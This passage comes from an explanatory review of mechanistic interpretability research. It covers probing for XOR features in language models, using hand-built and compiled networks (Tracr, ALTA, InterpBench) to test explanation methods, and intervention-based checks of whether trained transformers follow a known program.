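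Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. In the parity-first networks, the parity stayed correct on somewhat longer sequences than the full order did. Networks that used only doubling generally handled longer sequences.

Networks trained on the same task could learn either mechanism, and sometimes the order of the training data alone decided which. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn pure doubling, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-first mechanism. When Li and colleagues first trained the pretrained models to predict parity alone, those models also switched to the parity-first mechanism. A constructed model of either kind would therefore accurately describe only some of the networks that do this task.

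More layers do not seem to fix the failure on long inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares larger transformers of fixed depth with ones that run the same layers repeatedly. On state-tracking tasks, repetition substantially extended the range of lengths the networks could handle, and extra size did not bring a comparable gain. Even the repeating networks fell to near chance on much longer sequences.

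### XOR features in large language models

In all the networks so far, XOR was part of the task. In informal experiments in early 2024, a researcher found that linear probes could also read XORs from LLaMA-2-13B, an ordinary language model that had no apparent use for them. The inputs were true and false statements about the locations of cities, some of them negated. The researcher put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained the probes on the hidden state at the final full stop, in layer 14.

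The probes could detect whether the speaker was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and the XOR of the two, which is true when exactly one of them holds. They detected every XOR the experimenter tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The experimenter then shifted the negated and the other statements to the same average. After this, the probes could no longer detect negation, but they could still detect the XOR of speaker and negation.

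A linear probe cannot get XOR from two separate features, for the same reason that one attention head cannot compute it on two bits. The hidden state must therefore contain something that depends on both features together. It need not be XOR. If a and b are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

so a trace of AND is enough. In the online discussion, one reader suggested that the model might simply compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both rely on the same attention heads and compete for their attention. The probe would then be picking up interference.

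### Replications and the shuffled network

Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. One reader used a different model, with the speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature, but their accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75%. Another reader reported that the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in training.

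A linear probe can score 75% from the two features alone by computing OR, as the perceptrons stuck at 75% did. If the four cases are equally common, only a higher score is evidence that the hidden state contains more than those two features.

The original data also had a flaw. The training and test sets came from the same 1,500 statements and their negations, so a statement could be in one set and its negation in the other, and some probes scored well below 50%. This probably did not inflate the result for speaker and negation. A statement and its negation had the same speaker and therefore opposite XORs, so a probe that memorised the cities would have been wrong on the test set. The experimenter later repeated the probing with 10,000 inputs to check the low scores.

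To test whether readable XORs arise by chance in any large network, the experimenter shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, retrained the probes, and concluded from the results that chance was not the explanation. But a shuffled network does no useful computation, so this control cannot rule out that XORs are by-products of useful computation. The case against chance is also weaker because another reader got readable XORs from small random ReLU networks with residual connections, apparently as long as the input stored each feature redundantly.

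The number of dimensions in a model's hidden states also limits how many XORs linear probes can read. One reader applied a theorem of Forster to show that reading every XOR over subsets of n independent features takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, too few for all the XORs of even 25 features, so the finding can hold for many pairs of features but not for all combinations.

### Why ordinary probes still work

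If XORs are readable everywhere, it is puzzling that probes ever work on new kinds of data. Suppose we train a probe for feature a on examples where b is always 0. On those examples, a and a XOR b are identical, so training doesn't favor either one. If both are equally prominent in the hidden state, the probe learns an even mixture of the two. When b is 1, a and a XOR b have opposite values, so the mixture is always one half and the probe is no better than chance.

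The experimenter's probes generalized better than that. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though probes transferred less well from ordinary to negated statements. The XORs also accounted for much less of the variation in the hidden states than the basic features did.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation from a toy network trained to compute the AND of pairs of inputs. XOR turned out to be readable there although it was never a target. In terms of four groups of neurons, the weights for reading each quantity were:

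| Quantity | Group A | Group B1 | Group B2 | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 4 | −4 | 8/3 | −8/3 |
| XOR of both inputs | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 |

Reading XOR requires larger weights than reading the first input, and the usual training methods for probes penalise large weights. The squared weights add up to about 46 for the first input and 267 for XOR. The mixture of the two readings that minimises this sum is about 92% first input and 8% XOR. On examples where the second input is 1, this mixture gives about 0.08 when the first input is 0 and 0.92 when it is 1, so the probe still gets the right answer. This toy network is very different from a language model, but it shows how XOR can be easy to read, irrelevant to the task and mostly harmless to probes.

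### Readable and used

The participants disagreed about how likely language models are to actually use these XORs. Some would clearly be useful. The truth of a negated statement is the XOR of the original statement's truth and the presence of a negation, and the right reply to a question followed by "Yes" or "No" has a similar structure. It is harder to see a use for the XOR of "the text contains 'true'" and "the text contains 'banana'", one of the pairs the experimenter had in mind. One suggestion was that a model computes many combinations early on because later layers might use any of them. Another was that most XORs are accidents and a few are useful.

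The probing results fit all of these views. The experimenter counted a feature as represented if a linear probe could read it, and said this was a weaker standard than usual because it did not require the model to use the feature. Showing that the model uses the XOR feature would require changing the hidden state along the XOR direction, leaving both basic features unchanged, and finding that the model's predictions change as expected.

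*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) illustrates the risk with a transformer trained to find a particular digit of a number N in base B. An obvious method is to compute a power of B, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes could read the quantity from each of these stages, in layers broadly consistent with that order. The probes recovered the power of B with an R² of 1.00, the quotients with 0.96 and the final answer with 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. These results are weaker evidence for the staged method than they appear, because probes could already read the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree before training.

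## Hand-built and compiled networks as tests of explanation methods

The designer of a constructed network knows its mechanism, so researchers can use the network to test explanation methods. They apply a method without using their knowledge of the design, then check whether the result matches the actual mechanism.

### Heatmaps for four hand-built LSTMs

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, marked five attribution methods in this way. An attribution method scores each input symbol for its importance to the output, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. Hao wrote out the weights of four LSTMs, each of which solves its task perfectly:

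| Task | Example | How the network solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string have more as than bs? | aaab: yes | one counter, up for a and down for b |
| Does it contain ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other symbols in between? | acb: yes | seven counters |
| The same | acb: yes | a finite-state automaton |
| Which bracket has to close next? | [([] needs ) | a stack of open brackets |

The two networks for subsequences give the same answers, but one counts and the other moves between states, much like the two procedures for the XOR language.

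Occlusion, the simplest of the five methods, replaces a symbol's vector with zeros and measures how much the output changes. Saliency uses the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and gradient × input multiplies that derivative by the input's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a path from an all-zero input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the input's value. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units that produced it, working back layer by layer to the input.

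All five explanation methods gave wrong results on at least two of the networks. In the string aacb, the answer depends on both a's and the b. On the automaton network, three of the methods gave a score only to the b. On the bracket network, the three methods that use derivatives gave every symbol a score of zero.

Hao also measured the damage on the subsequence task. A program deleted the symbol with the highest score, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until the string no longer contained any of the four subsequences. A good method should get there with few deletions. The table gives the average share of the string that the program deleted:

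| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients performed nearly as well as possible on one network and close to randomly on another that gives identical answers. Someone studying a trained network doesn't know which kind it is and so, as Hao points out, can't know whether the method's heatmap is reliable.

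Some of these failures come from the way Hao built the networks. The weights push the LSTM's units so close to their limits that their derivatives are practically zero, so methods that rely on derivatives have almost no signal to use. In the network that compares the number of *a*s and *b*s, the counter returns to exactly 0 whenever the two are equal, and relevance propagation then gives every symbol so far a score of zero. When Hao made the gates slightly leaky, the counter stopped just short of 0 and these all-zero scores became much rarer. They appeared in 99.8% of test strings with the least leaky gates and in 22% with leakier ones that still gave perfect accuracy. A trained LSTM's counter would rarely reach exactly 0, so a method can fail on a hand-built network and still work on trained ones.

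Whether a heatmap is wrong can also depend on what it is meant to show. In the automaton network, a vector of zeros resets the machine to its start state, so occlusion measures how the network would classify the rest of the string on its own. This describes the network accurately, but Hao wanted the heatmap to show something else.

### From a program to weights

Hao had to work out each network separately. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, automates this work for transformers. Its input language, RASP, comes from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav. A RASP variable holds one value for every position in the string, and programs change these values with two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feedforward sublayer does. For each position, a select-aggregate operation chooses which positions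 to read from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

The main example in the paper, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of symbols so far that are x. It needs one elementwise operation, which checks whether each symbol is x, and one select-aggregate operation, which averages the results over the current and earlier positions:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
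| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr first draws a graph of which operations depend on which and lists every value each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a block of weights from a hand-made library. The check for x becomes a small feedforward network, and the average becomes an attention head. Tracr next assigns the blocks to layers. The feedforward network has to run before the attention head, but a transformer layer starts with attention, so the compiled network needs two layers, and the first and last of its four sublayers do nothing. Finally, Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions and writes out the matrices. Twelve of this network's 14 dimensions describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

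If we replace x with 1, the attention head computes the same average as Chiang and Cholak's first head, but with a causal mask. An XOR program would need the count itself, which RASP provides as a built-in operation, and then the remainder when the count is divided by two. Tracr would compile the remainder into a lookup table with an entry for every possible count, so the compiled network would have a maximum input length, like the hand-built perceptron.

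### Compressing a compiled network

Giving every variable its own dimensions is wasteful, and trained networks probably don't do it. They seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that translates between the original space and a smaller one wherever a layer reads or writes. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match the original network's output at every layer as well as its final output.

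In frac_prevs, the compressed network discarded the dimensions for a, b and c, which the task doesn't need. The variables that matter mostly kept separate dimensions. The input feature "this symbol is x" and the variable is_x partly shared space, probably because they carry nearly the same information.

When a compiled network for sorting numbers was compressed, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed clearly from the original's. The original stores each number's target position as a set of yes-or-no dimensions, one per position, while the compressed network stored it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the program no longer describes the network exactly, but also an opportunity to learn which encodings training tends to produce. Even light training can change a network's mechanism with little effect on its answers, which makes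 the original program a less reliable answer key for testing explanation methods.

### A compiled network that flips a state

Tracr turns a function of several variables into a table with an entry for every combination of their values, so the table grows quickly as variables are added. *ALTA* describes a compiler that stores only the rules a program needs. A program that recognises V particular strings of length N in an alphabet of K symbols can use V rules, whereas a full table has Kᴺ entries. ALTA programs can also contain loops, because all layers of the compiled transformer share the same weights and can be repeated as often as the input requires.

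The parity program uses such a loop. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first position starts as "done". In every layer, each position looks at its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the position itself is not, the position replaces its parity with the XOR of the two parities and becomes done. For 101:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
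| Start | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After two layers | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last position ends with 0, so the number of 1s is even. The three final values are also the automaton's states after each symbol (T, T and F). This transformer computes each state from the one before, which takes N − 1 layers for N bits, instead of counting as the fixed-depth constructions described earlier do. Hahn's limit on confidence does not apply, because it assumes a fixed number of layers.

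*ALTA* also uses compiled programs to investigate why training misses a solution that exists. The interpreter runs the program on the training examples and records every variable at every step. A transformer then trains on these records as well as on the final answers. The added records were enough for the transformer to learn the algorithm in some cases, but in others it still failed to learn it, which suggested a limitation of the architecture, such as its positional encoding.

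A related question is whether the training data exercise the whole program. A program is minimal for a training set if removing any part of it would change an answer on that set. If it is not minimal, some of the compiled weights can change without affecting any training example, even with the recorded steps as targets. The parity program above finds its left neighbour by position number, so the network cannot learn from strings of up to 20 bits how position 21 should find position 20. Encoding relative positions avoids this problem, because "one to the left" means the same thing at every position. According to the paper, experiments agreed with this analysis in cases where it predicted that the training data would not determine the test results.

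### The objection that compiled networks are too tidy

A method that passes on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, that no features overlap, and that the task uses only a small part of the available space. A method could do well just by looking for nonzero values. Lindner and colleagues anticipated the problem and described tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Rotating the dimensions, as they suggest, would make the variables harder to find, but it would not create overlap or add unused components for a method to rule out.

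Gupta and colleagues instead train new transformers to follow the compiled ones. Their method uses interchange interventions, the swaps described at the start, which replace part of the network's internal state on one input, the base, with the same part from its run on another input, the source. Making the same swap in the compiled program gives the expected output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the expected output.

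An earlier method by Geiger and others trained networks to score well on this measure, but it swaps only the components that correspond to something in the program, so the other components can also help compute the output. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by also swapping the components outside the intended circuit and penalising any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it made no errors on validation data under either kind of swap.

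Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, but the compiled programs usually need only one or two, so an explanation method has to rule out the unused heads.

### How good is the trained answer key?

The swaps worked as intended. In the 16 main networks, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and practically none in most networks. Swapping a component inside the circuit usually had a large effect, but in one network at least one such component had almost none. An explanation method that left this component out would get a lower score, even though leaving it out would be reasonable.

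By contrast, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of outputs in one network. This is probably because training only prevents these components from varying between inputs, so they can still add the same constant every time, and later layers can come to depend on it. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean their circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

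Two checks tested whether the new networks were realistic. On the frac_prevs task, the distribution of weights in one layer was close to that of an ordinarily trained network and far from Tracr's. The second check ran a circuit-finding method called ACDC on all three kinds of network and removed the components it rejected. The new networks' accuracy was then more closely correlated with that of ordinary networks than Tracr's was. Because these checks cover only the networks' statistics and their response to one method, they don't show that ordinary training would find the same circuit.

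On InterpBench, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had performed about equally on circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, while subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every connection at once from gradients, did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

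Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these small networks will also fail on large language models. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. The gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection, and they suggest that this could explain why two gradient-based methods did badly. Some failures may therefore be side effects of how the test networks were made, as with Hao's saturated LSTMs.

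Circuits that researchers find by hand are not a very reliable standard for testing explanation methods. In GPT-2, some components outside the published circuit for completing names had larger effects than some inside it.

### Later uses of the benchmark

Later studies have used InterpBench to learn what kinds of mistakes explanation methods make. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 of its networks and finds that 72% to 81% of their errors were missed connections rather than spurious ones. If this holds for larger models, the circuits these methods report are more likely to omit real connections than to include spurious ones.

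In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) treated a transformer as a graph of components and connections, and used known circuits to train a second network to predict which connections belong to the circuit. They measured the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. The median was 0.946 on 16 networks not used in training. It was still 0.926 when the second network could not pass information between connections, so most of its success came from the features of single connections. They limit their conclusions to networks of this kind. A detector trained on InterpBench could also pick up traces of the benchmark's training procedure, which ordinary networks would not contain.

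Tan and colleagues put 30 more programs through the same procedure to find more networks to train on. Only eight passed their check that the new network reproduced the program.

Finding a circuit doesn't explain what its parts do. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 163 components in 84 InterpBench networks and asked AI agents to work out what the components do. Each agent received a circuit with example inputs and outputs, and could observe the components, propose roles for them and test its proposals with interventions. Constructed circuits are useful here because an agent might remember the published explanation of a famous circuit, which is also why Khan and colleagues left out the circuit for completing names.

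| Model behind the agent | Correct role label (of five) | Quality of role description, 0 to 1 | Correct description of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

An agent that always gave the most common label would be right 44% of the time, so the label scores look better than they are. There is also a gap between the last two columns. An agent can often guess the task from the examples without looking inside the network, but the role descriptions depend on the mechanism, and the best agents earned less than 60% of the marks for them. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses and more often went wrong later, with incomplete tests or code that failed to run.

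All these studies are limited to relatively simple circuits, because someone has to be able to write the circuit down. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for ordinary language models, briefly mentions this limit. Each InterpBench network also does only one task, while a language model does a great many with the same components.

### Rebuilding a trained network by hand

A hand-written mechanism can also serve as a hypothesis about a trained network. In 2023, Stephen Casper published a one-layer transformer and challenged people to recover the secret rule behind its training labels. The rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pair of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 112, using three inequalities and a remainder after division by 8. Plotted with one row for each x, the labels form irregular stripes that change colour along curves.

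Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, suspected that the network stores a cut-off for each row and compares y with it. In the row x = 40, for example, the label is 0 up to y = 64 and 1 from y = 65, so the cut-off is 64.5 and the sign of y − 64.5 gives the label. Goldstein wrote a transformer that works this way. One attention head copies the cut-offs for x, another copies y, and 26 hidden units make the comparisons. The method failed at first on rows where the label changes twice, but worked once Goldstein gave more weight to stretches of one label that reach either end of the row. The finished network matched the rule on all 12,769 pairs.

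We learn little about Casper's network from the perfect match, because Goldstein calculated the cut-offs from the rule itself. The same method would reproduce almost any picture whose rows change colour no more than twice. Casper's network is also right on only 98.6% of pairs, with about 180 wrong, mostly near the curves. A faithful copy would make the same mistakes. When Goldstein added random noise to the values for y, the copy also made errors near the curves, but only some of them resembled the original's.

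Two other researchers had already argued that the trained network never learned the rule. When they replaced its attention weights with their averages, the network still gave the same answer on 92.9% of pairs. After the attention step, two directions in the hidden state were almost enough to separate the classes, and the final answer was roughly the AND of two yes-or-no tests along them. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in compressed form and filled in the gaps, so nobody could read the rule's equations from its weights.

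The two accounts may be similar, since a table of cut-offs is also a way to memorise shapes. A later analysis of the trained weights found that four of the 1,024 hidden units could reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. Three of the four covered the part of each row to one side of a rough boundary, which fits the idea of cut-offs. But both accounts predict most of the network's behaviour, and that is not enough to choose between them, as with the many interpretations of one trained perceptron.

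Goldstein also used a linear probe to predict each network's answer from its hidden state after attention. The probe was right 85.2% of the time on the trained network and 75.5% on the copy, which made Goldstein slightly less confident in the hypothesis. Reversing some of the subtractions raised the copy's score to 84.0% without changing its answers. Because Goldstein made this change after seeing the gap, the higher score is weak support for the hypothesis. The first comparison was more useful because it revealed an internal difference that comparing the copy with the rule could not have shown.

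### Testing a trained network against a program with an XOR step

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, made a more direct comparison. They trained two-layer transformers to add 1 to a binary number and tested them against a program in a version of RASP that allows only true-or-false values. For each position, the program copies the input bit, computes a carry that is 1 if all the bits to the right are 1, and outputs the XOR of the two. Adding 1 to 1011 gives 1100:

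| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output (XOR) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This XOR combines only two quantities, so it avoids the sensitivity that makes the XOR language hard to learn. The transformers trained on half of the possible numbers, or on half of a sample for the longest numbers. They reached perfect accuracy on the rest at every length tested, from 8 to 24 bits.

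Lu and colleagues test whether a network uses a carry by replacing its value on one input, the base, with its value on another, the source. For example, if the base is 1011 and the source is 1000, the carry at position 2 is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. The copied bit stays 0, so with the source's carry the program outputs 0 instead of 1. The swap succeeds if the network's output also changes to 0. For a yes-or-no variable, the success rate expected by chance is 0.5.

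Nobody knows in advance where the network stores its carry, or whether it has one. Lu and colleagues therefore use a search that looks for the single direction in the hidden state that gives the highest accuracy when they swap only the part along it. They fit the direction on 2,000 pairs of inputs and measure the accuracy on 1,000 others. For 16-bit numbers, they report:

| Where they swap | Copied bit | Carry | Output |
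|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention sublayer | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After the first feedforward sublayer | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| After the second attention sublayer | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After the second feedforward sublayer | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each variable's highest score, between 0.96 and 0.98, is where we would expect it from the program, with the copied bit first, then the carry, then the output. The scores were about 0.50 in an untrained transformer, so the search alone does not produce high scores. Linear probes could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the probes' directions scored only 0.68 to 0.82, so a direction that is good for reading a variable is not always the one the network uses.

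Even a score of 1 would not show how the network computes the carry, because the swaps test only whether it has a quantity that behaves like the carry. Attention could average the bits to the right, which amounts to counting, or find the nearest 0. Both methods would give the same carry and pass the test. Lu and colleagues also studied only this task and its mirror image, subtracting 1, and they say that larger networks may not store each variable along a single direction.

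A more serious problem is that Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.92 for swapping the carry after the last feedforward sublayer, where the accuracy cannot be higher than about 0.75. Only a linear readout remains after that sublayer. Suppose one input has bit 1 and carry 0, and another has bit 0 and carry 1. Both have output 1, and giving either of them the other's carry should change its output to 0. But with a linear readout, the swap raises one input's score by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so at most one of the two outputs can change. The same holds for inputs with bit 0 and carry 0, and bit 1 and carry 1. When Lu and colleagues choose pairs with different carries at random, the bits also differ in half of the pairs, and at most half of the swaps in those pairs can succeed.

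One of their controls is also hard to explain. When they replaced the program's XOR with OR, the score for the output fell to 0.54. But XOR and OR differ only when the bit and the carry are both 1, which happens at about one position in 16 for a random 16-bit number. A direction that carries the network's real output should therefore score well above 0.9 against the wrong program. Either the experiments differed from their description or some of the scores are wrong. The design is sound, but the measurements need to be repeated before they count as strong evidence that the network learned the program.
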